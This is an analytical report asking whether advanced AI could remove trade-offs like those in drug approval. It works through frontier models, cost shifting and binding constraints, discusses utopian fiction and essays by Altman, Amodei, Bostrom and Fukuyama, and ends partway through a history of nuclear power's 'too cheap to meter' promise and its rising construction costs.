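# Whether Advanced AI Can Remove the Trade-offs That Constrain Other Technologies

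## What a trade-off is and how one can ease

A trade-off is a situation in which people can get more of one valued thing only by giving up some of another. For example, new cancer medicines could reach patients years sooner if their makers tested them less, but then more useless or harmful medicines would reach patients too. Most technologies require people to give up some money, resources, safety or other good. Some writers hold that a capable enough artificial intelligence (AI) would be an exception, because intelligence could find a way around almost any trade-off. Others answer that many trade-offs do not come from a shortage of intelligence.

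The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether a drug may be sold in the United States, has to choose openly between faster approval and stronger evidence. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Kaplan, 2026) reviewed every novel drug the agency approved from 2016 to 2024 and found that, from 2017, approvals were most often based on a single study. Relying on one study may get treatments to patients faster, but it leaves doctors with weaker evidence that the treatments work. *The overlooked reason why new drugs take so long* (Macias, 2026) covered an estimate that approving drugs one year sooner would be worth more than $10 trillion to consumers and producers. Whether anyone has to give something up for that gain depends on how the year is saved.

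### A frontier for speed and safety

Some invented numbers help here. Suppose 100 bad drugs (useless or harmful ones) come up for testing. Laboratory checks catch 20 of them before any patient trial begins, and after that every two years of trials halve the number still undetected. The number that reach patients after $t$ years of trials is then

$$M(t) = 80 \times 2^{-t/2}$$

so two years of trials let 40 bad drugs through, four years 20, six years 10 and eight years 5. These pairs lie on the *frontier*, the set of best achievable combinations of two or more goods, given present knowledge and resources. An agency on the frontier that wants to go from six years to four has to accept ten more bad drugs. Economists call a change a *Pareto improvement* if it makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off. A move along the frontier cannot be one as long as somebody cares about each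 of the two goods: the patient who was waiting gains, and the patient who takes one of the ten extra drugs loses.

Real agencies are seldom on the frontier. Suppose this one takes eight years and lets 10 bad drugs through because two of those years go to queues and duplicated paperwork. Without that waste, it could either finish in six years and let through the same 10, or spend all eight years on testing and let through only 5. Patients gain either way, and the only people who might lose are those who made a living from the delay.

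Actual trials probably contain some waste of this kind. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *Machines of Loving Grace* that bureaucracy and regulatory requirements add unnecessary time to them. In September 2026 the FDA announced a pilot programme that pairs drugmakers with research institutions to get medicines into human testing sooner (Wu, 2026, *FDA launches pilot program to speed up early US drug research*). The pilot is part of a wider US health department plan. In July, Bilodeau (2026, *HHS plan to speed drug research won’t remove ‘self-inflicted’ delays*) had questioned how much of the waste that plan would remove.

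Invention, by contrast, moves the frontier. Suppose researchers build a cell model that predicts harm in people so well that one year of trials now achieves what used to take two.

| Years of trials | Bad drugs reaching patients, old frontier | Bad drugs reaching patients, new frontier |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 | 40 |
| 2 | 40 | 20 |
| 3 | 28 | 10 |
| 4 | 20 | 5 |
| 6 | 10 | 1 |

An agency that used to take six years and let through 10 can now take three years and let through 10, or take four and let through 5. Amodei expects AI to help in roughly this way, through animal and cell models that better predict what a drug will do in people. He also points to the drugs themselves. Much of the slowness of trials, he argues, comes from the need to evaluate drugs that barely work, and the statistics bear him out. By a common rule of thumb, a trial needs about $16/d^2$ patients in each group, where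 $d$ is the drug's average effect divided by the standard deviation of outcomes among patients. With $d = 0.1$ that is 1,600 patients per group; with $d = 0.4$ it is 100. A drug four times as strong needs a sixteenth of the patients, so better drugs can move the frontier as surely as better tests can. (A trial of 100 people can still miss a rare side effect, however strong the drug.)

An agency on the new frontier still faces a trade-off. Cutting the wait from three years to two raises the number of bad drugs let through from 10 to 20. On the old frontier, the same level of safety took six years, and cutting that to five added only about 4 bad drugs. Saving a year from a given level of safety therefore lets through more bad drugs than it used to. Saving a year from a given waiting time lets through fewer, since going from four years to three now adds 5 bad drugs, where it used to add 8. People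 who call a trade-off "milder" after an invention usually mean that both goods have improved. Both have improved here, but we can't infer much from that about the rate of exchange at whatever point the agency picks next.

Now suppose that nobody invents anything. The agency, back on the old frontier, approves each drug after four years and finishes the other two years of trials while the drug is on sale. By year six, the number of bad drugs on the market has fallen to 10. An official who reported only the wait and the final count would list four years and 10 bad drugs, a combination beyond the old frontier. The report would omit the two years in which patients took, and somebody paid for, up to 10 extra bad drugs. This is *cost shifting*, which means lowering a cost for one party by moving it to other people, other places or a later time.

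The FDA's accelerated approval pathway, created in 1992, comes close to this arrangement. It allows drugs for serious conditions onto the market based on interim measures, such as scans or laboratory results, and requires the makers to confirm the benefit afterwards. In *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*, Naci, Shahzad and colleagues (2025) estimated the effects of 90 cancer uses approved this way between 2012 and 2020 on patients in Medicare, the federal insurance programme for people aged 65 and over. Early access reached about 179,000 patients, added 76,164 years of life and cost Medicare an extra $20.1 billion. Three of the 90 approvals accounted for 68% of the added years. Only 45% of the patients received a drug for a use with a demonstrated survival benefit, and 17% received one for a use that later lost its approval. The extra spending per year of life gained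 ranged from about $26,000 for melanoma to $4.5 million for breast cancer.

Those figures are approximate because they come from a model that uses survival curves fitted to published medians and usage shares extrapolated from one private insurer. Cancer drugs can also help patients in ways other than extending survival. Still, the pathway clearly helped some patients. It spared patients a delay while uncertainty about the drugs remained, but much of the burden of that uncertainty fell instead on people who took drugs that did not lengthen their lives and on the public budget that paid for them.

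Cost shifting can therefore be worth doing, but any benefit it produces comes with a matching loss somewhere, because it doesn't change the combinations available to everyone together. Ending waste can produce a benefit without a matching loss because the wasted years were producing nothing. Invention can too, because it adds combinations that weren't available before. To tell whether the frontier has moved or a cost has only shifted, one has to count the gains and losses of everyone affected over a long enough period.

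### Which limit holds things back

Whether more intelligence would move a frontier depends on the *binding constraint*, the limit currently holding the result back. Easing any other limit changes little. Amodei gives the example of an air force that has run out of planes and gains nothing by hiring pilots, and he lists factors that could limit even very capable AI in the same way. In drug development, suppose hospitals can run 20 mid-stage trials a year and laboratories propose 100 candidates. If AI raises the number of candidates to 1,000, the hospitals still run 20 trials. Pearlman (2026), in *The Power of the Gatekeeper*, compares AI-designed drugs to sports cars stuck behind a single slow toll booth, which stands for Phase 2, the stage at which researchers first seriously test whether a drug works in patients.

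AI could still help by choosing better drug candidates to test. Szalay, writing for the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, calculated that cutting the failure rate at each step of drug discovery by a fifth, say from 30% to 24%, would halve the cost of a project. The effect is large because the gains multiply across steps. Over eight such steps, the share of candidates that survive would rise from about 6% to 11%.

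DeBardeleben (2026), in *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce*, takes up the general form of this reply. He argues that if machine reasoning becomes abundant, experiments and trustworthy evidence become the scarce part of science. He accepts the objection that capable machines would also get better at choosing experiments and checking results, since both involve reasoning. The remaining limit, in his view, is whatever inference cannot supply, such as a measurement that nobody has taken. That seems right, though it leaves open how many measurements a much better reasoner would need. Economists have built the same idea into growth models with "weak links", essential tasks whose low output limits total output.

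### A strong claim and a moderate one

People who expect AI to relieve society of trade-offs may be making the strong claim that advanced enough AI would leave none, or the moderate claim that it would make many important ones much milder. Speakers often fail to distinguish the two. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) used language models to extract chains of reasoning about AI from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast. In one chain, abundance relaxes or eliminates zero-sum trade-offs, which combines the moderate claim with the strong one. *AI and the Economy* (2026) makes a moderate claim that AI may make many knowledge-intensive services far less scarce, while land, energy, physical resources and human time remain limited.

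In the drug example, the strong claim would require no wait and no bad drugs. Faster trials cannot achieve this, because 80 bad drugs get through at $t = 0$ however good the trials are. But if invention cut the halving time from two years to one week, ten weeks of trials would let through fewer than one bad drug in a thousand. The trade-off would still exist, but hardly anyone would care about it. A single permanent counterexample therefore refutes the strong claim, but the refutation may matter little in practice. The moderate claim is harder to refute and to establish, because "many" and "much milder" require case-by-case evidence.

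Both claims also depend on how capable the AI is. Amodei uses *powerful AI* for a system that outperforms Nobel Prize winners in most relevant fields, works on its own for days or weeks, and can do anything a person could do through a computer, including directing laboratory equipment. It runs in millions of copies at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Amodei kept the definition in a later essay on risks, *The Adolescence of Technology*, and asked readers to picture 50 million such geniuses appearing somewhere in the world.

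*Superintelligence* usually means AI that far exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks, though some definitions require it to outperform large organisations. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) use the stricter definition in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report. Their superintelligence would reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and would do so in a tenth of the time or less. They add that even this system would not be all-knowing or all-powerful.

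### Kinds of constraint

Such a system would face different kinds of constraints. *Physical and logical limits* apply to any agent. For example, no signal can travel faster than light, and no computer program can determine, for every possible program, whether that program will ever stop. *Resource limits* come from a stock or capacity that people cannot quickly increase. A telescope, for example, has a limited number of observing hours each year, regardless of who writes the proposals to use it.

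Other constraints come from dealings between people. *Competitive limits* arise where parties want a larger share of the same thing. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives the example of the United States and China, which might by default compete for a greater share of the world's resources and perhaps sabotage each other. If both become more capable at once, their shares may not change. *Coordination limits* arise where every party would gain from a deal but the deal still fails. According to the same paper, a deal can fail because transaction costs (the costs of finding a partner, agreeing terms and enforcing the deal) are too high, or because one party refuses to share private information.

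*Conflicts between values* can persist when everyone agrees on the facts. Forrest, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Perspectives on Approval Speed vs Evidentiary Certainty*, interviewed 30 US patients with breast cancer. The patients were most willing to accept uncertainty about a drug if they had no other treatment left or if the expected benefit was transformative. One thought the FDA took too long, while another thought it sometimes approved drugs too soon. Two such patients could accept the same frontier between speed and certainty and still prefer different points on it. A better test would shrink what they disagree about, but the agency would still have to decide when to approve a drug.

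### What the evidence can show

Six kinds of evidence bear on the strong and moderate claims, and each has its own weakness. Writings show what people believe and why, but only as far as they spell it out. Koçak and colleagues found that 76% of the conclusions in their podcast interviews rested on at least one unstated premise. The record of earlier technologies shows what happened to real costs and who bore them, but no earlier technology did the reasoning itself, so the comparison may not hold where it matters most.

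Proofs in mathematics and physics are the strongest evidence that something is impossible, given their assumptions, but they are poor guides to how close we already are to the limit. Genewein and colleagues concede that it is hard to tell from the limits they list whether a superintelligence could cure ageing or restore the pre-industrial climate. Economic and bargaining models show what follows from their assumptions, but not that those assumptions are true. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (2026), which models who gains when AI automates production, states that all its numerical results are synthetic simulations.

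Experiments can isolate a cause, for instance by giving only some negotiators an AI assistant, but they usually involve small stakes and whatever systems exist at the time. Everyday use of AI involves real stakes, but the easiest thing to measure there is how much AI is used. DeBardeleben cites OpenAI's measurement that by mid-August 2026 its research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour workdays of AI agents for every human workday, and he cautions that such throughput does not necessarily lead to scientific progress.

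## The claim in utopian writing and in essays by AI company leaders

The hope that knowledge could free people from hard choices is about four hundred years old, and storytellers have worked it out in the most detail. Francis Bacon's *New Atlantis* (1620s) describes an island where a research college called Salomon's House pursues "the effecting of all things possible". Its fellows prolong life and make plants flower out of season. Twelve of the thirty-six sail abroad in disguise to collect books and reports of experiments, so even here reasoning alone does not supply the facts. Bacon assumes the fellows would use their power well, but they still have to choose between openness and safety. They meet to decide which inventions to publish, swear an oath to conceal the rest, and keep some even from the state. Bacon never shows them disagreeing about these decisions.

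In Edward Bellamy's *Looking Backward* (1888), the second-bestselling novel of nineteenth-century America, abundance comes from better organisation, with little help from invention. A Bostonian falls asleep in 1887 and wakes in 2000, when the nation has become the only employer. Every citizen joins an "industrial army", begins with three years of manual labour, and spends an equal share of the national product with a credit card. Most of the abundance comes from ending waste. The hero's host blames the old poverty on rival firms that duplicated one another's work and on slumps that idled workers and machines.

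Bellamy assumes away the problem of incentives. The host explains that officials have no motive for corruption because nobody can profit from office. Unpleasant work still exists, however. The planners shorten the hours of a hard trade such as mining until enough people volunteer, but shorter shifts require more miners, who then produce nothing else. People who can work but refuse go to prison on bread and water. Even sick and disabled people do light tasks in a separate "invalid corps".

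Iain M. Banks added the intelligent machines. In his Culture novels, published from 1987, hugely capable computers called Minds run a spacefaring civilisation that has no money and hardly any laws. The critic Alan Jacobs, in *The Ambiguous Utopia of Iain M. Banks*, credits the Minds' work with making the Culture a "post-scarcity" society, and points out that no Mind in the books ever harms a person. So Banks assumes that the machines can produce nearly anything and that they want what is good for people. Damnjanović (2023), in *Fully Automated Luxury Gay Space Communism*, finds the Culture's political structure somewhat unclear.

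Banks (1994), in *A Few Notes on the Culture*, began by reminding readers that the Culture was only a story. He attributed its harmony partly to life in space, not to intelligence alone. He reasoned that people who live for generations in ships and habitats surrounded by vacuum need one another to stay alive, which would make them cooperative at home and easygoing towards other ships. He called this "socialism within, anarchy without", in a passage that Crooked Timber's *Iain Banks has died* (2013) reproduces.

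Some trade-offs persist even in the Culture, because material abundance doesn't resolve them. In *Look to Windward* (2000), more people want to attend a composer's premiere than the arena can seat, and citizens who can have any material object they like start trading favours for tickets. In *Consider Phlebas* (1987), the Culture fights a war that kills hundreds of billions, because its opponents want to spread their religion and the Culture won't let them.

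### A world where everything possible is easy

The philosopher Nick Bostrom tried to find out what would remain if technology went as far as it could. Bostrom (2024), in *Deep Utopia*, uses the term *technological maturity* for a state in which people have nearly every technological capability that is physically possible. He arrives at it by way of a ladder of utopias, each of which removes more of what people now struggle with:

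1. In a utopia of governance and culture, people have good laws and customs, but their technology need not be better than ours.
2. In a post-scarcity utopia, everyone has plenty of material goods.
3. In a post-work utopia, machines do the jobs.
4. In a post-instrumental utopia, nobody needs to make an effort for any practical purpose, including private ones such as keeping fit or learning a language.
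5. In a plastic utopia, people can reshape almost anything at will, including their own bodies and minds.

Most of the comfort in Bellamy's Boston comes from the first rung. Banks's Culture is much higher on the ladder, since its citizens can change sex or secrete drugs from their own glands by thinking about it. Hammerton (2024), in a review also titled *Deep Utopia*, gives Bostrom's examples of the fourth rung, which may be the least familiar: tiny robots that condition a person's muscles overnight, and brain editing that installs a skill without study. Bostrom calls the loss of paid work "shallow redundancy" and the loss of any need for effort "deep redundancy".

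Even on the top rung, Bostrom keeps several limits. Physics still applies, land is finite, and people cannot all have positional goods (goods valued for rank or exclusivity) or all control one another. According to Smith's blog post for The Times of Israel, Bostrom also considers whether universal luxury might increase population growth until there was no longer enough to keep everyone in luxury. Bostrom asks readers to suppose that people develop superintelligence safely and ethically and then use it well, but he does not argue that AI will bring about such a world. His supposition assumes away most of what this report calls coordination limits and conflicts between values.

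Bostrom's defence of life in such a world involves a further trade-off. If all effort is redundant, people may lose the kind of meaning that comes from producing something of value. According to Hammerton, Bostrom replies that intense pleasure and beauty might make up for the loss, and that people could still find meaning in loving and appreciating what is good. The first reply accepts less of that kind of meaning in exchange for more pleasure and beauty, and Hammerton objects that Bostrom never works out how to weigh these goods against each other.

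In his review of *Deep Utopia* on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander discusses a harder case that Bostrom mentions in passing. A climber wants to gain meaning from climbing Everest, but only a climb with a real chance of death would count. As long as a machine will rescue her from any crevasse, she doesn't have what she wants. Bostrom suggests zones where no machine will help. Alexander asks what should happen if she falls, changes her mind and begs for rescue, and whether the law should allow zones without a safe word. No invention can give her both guaranteed safety and real danger, because each excludes the other by definition. This case seems to me to refute the strong claim outright, although few people would worry much about a world whose worst remaining trade-offs were of this kind.

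The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel thinks worse trade-offs would remain. In *Evolutionary Considerations Against a Plastic Utopia* (2025), he argues that Bostrom mentions competition for rank and for control over others but underrates both. He reasons that natural selection requires only that some entities reproduce more than others and pass on the traits responsible. The first AI system that can copy itself and keep its copies' design stable therefore starts a lineage. If copies appear faster than they disappear, the lineage grows exponentially, and everyone else, including those with no interest in reproducing, has to compete with it for resources.

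He allows his imagined descendants nearly all the energy within a region whose edge expands at almost the speed of light. It still runs out, as a little arithmetic shows. The volume of such a region grows with the cube of time. If a lineage doubles every century, the share of each member after $t$ years is proportional to

$$t^3 \times 2^{-t/100}$$

Between year 1,000 and year 10,000, the region grows a thousandfold, while the lineage doubles 90 times, which multiplies it by about $10^{27}$. The lineage can't grow that much. Slower reproduction would only delay the point at which either an agreement to reproduce less or a shortage of resources stops the growth.

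Schwitzgebel does not predict that the competition would be violent, since evolution often rewards cooperation. He expects a future without reproductive competition to be unstable, because a single expanding lineage would restart the competition. This seems right if nobody can stop such a lineage. If all the powerful parties could agree on and enforce a limit on reproduction, everyone could still have plenty, but the trade-off would then be between abundance per person and the freedom to reproduce.

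### Intelligence and energy as the limiters

In *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, calls intelligence and energy the "fundamental limiters on human progress" and expects both to become wildly abundant in the 2030s. If both are abundant and governance is good, he writes, "we can theoretically have anything else".

Altman describes several self-reinforcing loops. AI already helps researchers build better AI, and a decade of research might come to take a year or a month. Once manufacturers have built the first million humanoid robots conventionally, the robots could mine ore, drive trucks and run factories to make more robots and build chip plants and data centres. As data centres come to build other data centres, he expects the cost of intelligence to fall to near the cost of electricity. He puts the average ChatGPT query at about 0.34 watt-hours. At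 ten cents per kilowatt-hour, a dollar would buy the electricity for roughly 29,000 queries, though an AI agent that works for hours uses far more than a single query. He concludes that "intelligence too cheap to meter" is within reach, a phrase that echoes an old slogan about nuclear power.

The loops make it plausible that anything people produce with labour and energy could become much cheaper. Altman's "anything else" is a much broader claim, since it includes things like land on a particular street, which cheap robots can't make more of. His claim also depends heavily on good governance, a condition he puts in brackets. Governments deal with problems that labour and energy don't solve, such as agreeing on who gets what and protecting against people who would use the new abundance to do harm. Assuming good governance therefore means assuming that the coordination limits are already under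 control.

Altman proposes first solving the alignment problem, by which he means robustly guaranteeing that AI systems act on what people collectively want over the long term. He would then make superintelligence cheap, widely available and not too concentrated with any person, company or country. He writes that society could get "maximum upside and minimal downside" if it can harness people's collective will and wisdom.

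Read literally, that phrase describes a world with no trade-off between benefit and risk. Altman probably doesn't mean it literally. He expects whole classes of jobs to disappear and some things to "go really wrong", and he wants users to have a lot of freedom within broad bounds that society has to set. If society has to set bounds, then more freedom still brings more harm at some point. The order of his steps also involves a trade-off, because every month a developer spends on alignment before release is a month when people go without the benefits and a rival may release first.

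### How intelligence might get round other limits

Dario Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, published in October 2024, is longer and much more careful. Amodei begins by rejecting two extreme views. The first is that superior intelligence would transform the world in seconds or days. He answers that building hardware and running biological experiments take time, and that intelligence "isn't magic fairy dust". The second is that data and social factors already limit progress so much that better intelligence would add little. He answers that he can think of hundreds of problems on which a large group of very smart people would drastically speed up progress.

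He thinks the truth lies between the two, and suggests asking about the *marginal returns to intelligence*, meaning how much a little more intelligence improves a result when everything else stays fixed. The returns are low wherever something else limits the result. He lists five such limiting factors and argues that they hold in the short run, but that some give way in the long run.

| Limiting factor | Amodei's example | A way round it in the long run |
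|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Cells and animals grow at a fixed pace, and many experiments have to follow one another | Methods that learn from cells in a dish what used to take live animals |
| Need for data | Particle physicists have many theories and too little accelerator data to choose between them | A bigger accelerator, which AI might help to build sooner |
| Intrinsic complexity | Nobody can predict a chaotic system, such as three bodies in mutual orbit, very far ahead | None for chaos in general; in biology, better tools for measurement and intervention |
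| Constraints from humans | Legal requirements on clinical trials, people's habits, the behaviour of governments | A better trial system, or new jurisdictions with less bureaucracy |
| Physical laws | Nothing travels faster than light, and erasing a bit of information takes a minimum of energy | None |

Over time, he writes, intelligence "increasingly routes around the other factors", even if they never fully dissolve. Suppose a research project takes ten years, with eight spent on thinking, planning and badly chosen experiments, and two on waiting for animals to age. Thinking ten times as fast cuts the project to 2.8 years, and thinking infinitely fast cuts it to two. The two-year wait is fixed in the short run, but in the long run researchers can look for ways to shorten it, perhaps with a cell test that takes three months.

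Amodei does not discuss whether each route in the table moves the frontier. Replacing an animal experiment with a dish of cells does move it. A new jurisdiction with less bureaucracy might only end waste, or it might also shift risk onto the patients who enrol there, depending on which rules it drops.

Amodei forecasts that AI could bring 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within 5 to 10 years. He bases this on a small class of discoveries, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR, that gave biologists a general way to measure or alter living things. He estimates that biologists make about one of these discoveries a year, and that together they drive more than half of the field's progress. He thinks there would be ten times as many if there were many more talented researchers, for several reasons. The same few people often make more than one, and many began as small, poorly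 funded projects. Many could also have come years earlier. Biologists had known about the bacterial system behind CRISPR since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to see that they could use it for editing. Finally, most of these discoveries do not depend on one another, so AI systems could work on them in parallel.

This is evidence that ingenuity has been scarce in biology, but it is weaker than it looks. The list includes only discoveries that succeeded, and we don't know how many equally clever ideas failed because an experiment was too slow or a measurement was impossible. People who make one great discovery also find it easier to get money and staff for the next. I still expect better reasoning to raise the rate of discovery considerably, because the delay over CRISPR is hard to explain by a shortage of anything else. Amodei is very sceptical that 100 years of progress could happen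 in one year, because experiments need some minimum number of rounds.

His confidence falls as the subject moves from nature to people. He is less sure that AI can deliver economic growth and reduce inequality than that it can invent technologies, because human constraints and complexity weigh more heavily in an economy. He is somewhat sceptical that an AI could solve the "socialist calculation problem", the problem of how a central planner could allocate goods well without market prices. Here he parts company with Banks, who thought a planned economy could outdo a market one. (Amodei records a counterargument from the economist Erik Brynjolfsson: companies such as Walmart and Uber may now understand consumers better than any decentralised process could.)

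He makes no optimistic forecast about peace, observing that conflict is adversarial and that AI can in principle help both sides. He sees "no strong reason" to expect it to favour democracy and peace in the way he expects it to favour health. He proposes that a coalition of democracies gain a clear advantage in AI and then offer to share the benefits with countries that support its strategy. The coalition would be trying to win a competition that would continue at least until the losing side accepted the offer.

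Yet Amodei ends on a more hopeful note, with an example from fiction. In Banks's *The Player of Games*, a citizen of the Culture visits a brutal empire that chooses its ruler through an intricate game, and beats the emperor by playing in the Culture's spirit. Amodei uses the story to illustrate his view that fairness and cooperation are a winning strategy because they tend to bring people onto the same side. He may be right, and he gives some reasons of his own, but the novel is not evidence for this view because Banks decided who would win the game.

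Altman and Amodei both run companies that sell AI. Their financial interest is a reason to check their arguments more carefully, but not much of a reason to reject them. Amodei acknowledges the problem, and says he had written little about AI's benefits before partly because he did not want to sound like a propagandist.

Some readers thought Amodei had been too cautious. When his essay appeared on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI and rationality, one commenter objected that he pictures a million AIs slightly smarter than the smartest humans staying at that level for a decade, when they would presumably build still smarter AIs and far more computers to run them on. Amodei addresses this in a footnote, where he says that AI will probably improve itself but that factors other than intelligence will limit what the improvement can achieve. A second commenter did not see how anyone could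 be confident that most of these bottlenecks could not be overcome with many times more intellectual labour than civilisation has ever spent on any subject. Another suggested that robots or molecular machines could also speed up the experiments.

The first commenter also estimated that energy production might grow more than ten-billion-fold by 2035 if AI beats top human experts in 2027 and whoever is in charge goes as fast as possible. People now use energy at a rate of about 20 trillion watts. Ten billion times that is over a million times the sunlight that reaches the Earth, so within eight years someone would have to build collectors in space that caught about one part in two thousand of the Sun's output. No law of physics forbids this, but the lack of proof that a bottleneck is permanent doesn't show that anyone will get past it by a given date. *Dario probably doesn't believe in superintelligence*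 takes the same side as the commenter, but acknowledges that it has no new argument for why much greater intelligence would achieve so much more.

An Anthropic employee who joined the discussion of Amodei's essay thought changes on that scale were likely in the long run if AI is aligned, but put the odds of them happening within the essay's 5 to 10 years at 30–40%. He also suggested that humanity may not want things to move so fast. If so, there is a trade-off between getting the benefits sooner and having time to adjust to them.

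### Limits that people impose on one another

In *Superintelligence Isn't Enough* (2025), the political scientist Francis Fukuyama rejects the premise, shared by Altman and his critics, that a lack of intelligence is the binding constraint on economic growth. People today already have more cognitive ability between them than at any earlier time. He expects large productivity gains from AI, but no explosion of growth.

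He argues that the planet could not sustain eight billion people at an American standard of living, and that growth of 10% a year would soon exhaust land, water and energy. Growth at that rate does multiply output about 117 times in 50 years, but his argument assumes that production methods stay the same, and the optimists expect those methods to change. He also argues that engineers have to build a thing, watch it fail and modify it, and that no amount of superintelligence will ever be enough to simulate how objects behave in the real world. "Ever" is too strong, since aircraft designers already replace many wind-tunnel tests with simulations. Some testing will surely remain, as Amodei agrees, and the dispute is about how much.

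Fukuyama's third reason is the best. An engineer at a leading AI company had suggested in a talk that advanced AI would soon be able to bring clean water to struggling cities in poor countries. Fukuyama replies that everybody already knows what a good municipal water system looks like. Residents don't want to pay higher charges, unionised workers don't want to lose their jobs to automation, and shopkeepers don't want the street torn up. The finance minister has other priorities. In many places a water mafia buys water where it is cheap, resells it at extortionate prices, and will use violence against anyone who interferes.

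Better technology could reduce some of these objections. If a new system is worth $100 million to residents and costs workers, shopkeepers and taxpayers a total of $60 million, the residents could in principle compensate them all and still gain $40 million, a Pareto improvement among these groups. If AI finds a way to lay pipes cheaply without digging up the street, the losses might fall to $20 million, making a deal easier to reach. Fukuyama therefore overstates the case when he writes that a machine which understood these problems would have "no way" of overcoming them. The mafia also loses, because residents stop overpaying, but they may well refuse to compensate people who have been robbing them. Somebody then has to defeat the mafia, and intelligence helps with that only if the side that wants to do it is the one that has it.

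Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, who study AI's effects on society, accept much of this but also take seriously the bottlenecks between a capability and its effects. Their paper *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026) sorts opinions by whether people take AI's transformative potential seriously and whether they take these bottlenecks seriously. People who see only the potential hold what the paper calls technological determinism, the view that superintelligence will eliminate the bottlenecks on its own. Those who see only the bottlenecks treat existing institutions as fixed and want to shape technology to fit them.

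Their example is medicine. Determinists say that superintelligence will rapidly cure nearly all diseases. Their opponents answer that clinical trials are the bottleneck, because regulations and safety risks make them slow. Kapoor and colleagues agree, but think the discussion should go on to ask whether drug testing can become faster, for example by examining what stands in the way of testing by computer simulation or how regulators might reorganise their work. They expect the pace of progress to depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on advances in AI's capabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor had already opposed both utopian and dystopian visions in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), which counts even electricity and the internet as "normal".

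Kapoor and colleagues attribute determinism to many AI chief executives, citing Amodei's forecast of a compressed century as an example. The label fits Amodei badly, because he lists the bottlenecks, calls some of them absolute, and proposes to improve clinical trials in much the same way they do. They disagree mainly about timing. Amodei thinks AI could get around enough of the obstacles in biology to transform it within a decade, while Kapoor and colleagues think people would have to change their institutions first, which they do slowly. How long clinical trials take over the coming years should help to settle the disagreement.

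### The argument in premises

None of these optimists sets out the whole argument step by step. The following is a rough reconstruction from Altman's and Amodei's writing, with the gaps filled in.

1. **AI will become much better than people at reasoning, planning and invention.** A story can only assume this. It takes measurement to support it, and on more than one kind of task: Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between AI's performance where success is easy to verify and its performance on open-ended work.
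2. **People accept many of today's trade-offs only because nobody yet knows a better way.** This needs evidence from particular cases. CRISPR's 25-year delay counts in favour, and Fukuyama's water system counts against.
3. **Where something other than knowledge is the binding constraint, such as time, data, materials or energy, AI can enlarge it or replace it soon enough to matter.** A novelist can skip the waiting. Physics, the record of earlier technologies and economic models have to show how much of it anyone could really skip.
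4. **AI can also ease the limits that people impose on one another, or else plenty will make those limits matter less.** Amodei doubts the first half where conflict is concerned. The second resembles an argument that the engineer K. Eric Drexler makes about rivalry between states. Bargaining models and experiments with negotiators bear on both halves.
5. **The gains do not come from cost shifting, and AI brings no new cost as large as the ones it removes.** Altman makes this depend on solving alignment, and Amodei assumes that all goes well. Only a count of who pays, in places where people already use AI, can test it.
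6. **A world with few trade-offs is coherent, and people would want to live in it.** Here a story is good evidence. Banks shows in detail how such a life might go, and readers can tell whether it attracts them. Alexander complains that Bostrom included no such story, and doubts that he could write one himself.

The strong claim requires the second, third and fourth premises to hold for every trade-off, and the climber on Everest is a counterexample. The moderate claim requires them to hold only for many important trade-offs. Its weakest premise is the fourth, because Amodei argues at length for the second and third but declines to forecast that AI will favour peace, and Altman asks for good governance in advance.

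## What happened to earlier technologies promised as nearly free

In 1954 Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, told a meeting of science writers that their children would enjoy "electrical energy too cheap to meter", a slogan Altman later adapted for intelligence. Defenders of nuclear power have argued that Strauss meant fusion, which joins light atoms, not fission, which splits heavy ones and powers today's reactors. *Too Cheap to Meter*, by the historian of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, reports no evidence for this in Strauss's papers. A few days after the speech, when radio interviewers asked about fission plants, Strauss repeated the forecast and said he hoped to live to see it come true.

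Power companies disliked the phrase from the start. The president of one Ohio utility called it a myth, because fuel made up so little of a customer's electric bill. Replacing coal with uranium removes most of the fuel cost and most of the smoke, but the main constraint, the cost of building the plant, remains. According to MIT Climate Portal's *Are nuclear power plants too expensive to build?* (2026), construction accounts for 65–70% of the cost of nuclear electricity and fuel for less than 10%.

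Construction then became more expensive. American plants begun in the late 1960s cost at most $1,000 per kilowatt of capacity in 2010 dollars, and those begun ten years later cost nine times as much, according to the Institute for Progress' *Why Does Nuclear Power Plant Construction Cost So Much?* (2023). Planners usually expect the opposite. They assume that cost $C$ falls as total installed capacity $x$ grows, so that

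$$C \propto x^{-b}$$

and each doubling of capacity cuts the cost by a fraction $1 - 2^{-b}$, called the learning rate. One international guideline for reactors puts that rate at 6%. Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020), in *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction*, examined 107 American plants and estimated it at minus 115%. Over three doublings, the guideline predicts a 17% fall in cost, while the estimated rate implies a tenfold rise. Nor does the average hide designs that got cheaper with practice. Costs rose for all four of the standard designs that builders had repeated most, and in three of them the first plant was the cheapest.

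Between 1976 and 1987, 72% of the increase in the cost of building nuclear plants came from indirect costs such as engineering services, supervision and temporary buildings, rather than from reactor hardware. Regulators kept changing the rules while plants were under construction, so crews had to tear out finished work. The Institute for Progress cites a 1980 study in which nearly 75% of craft workers' hours were lost or unproductive. Some of the new rules did address real dangers. Designers had not considered earthquakes until a company proposed a plant near the San Andreas fault. Some of the extra money therefore bought safety, which is a move along the frontier between cost and safety, but a lot of it was wasted.

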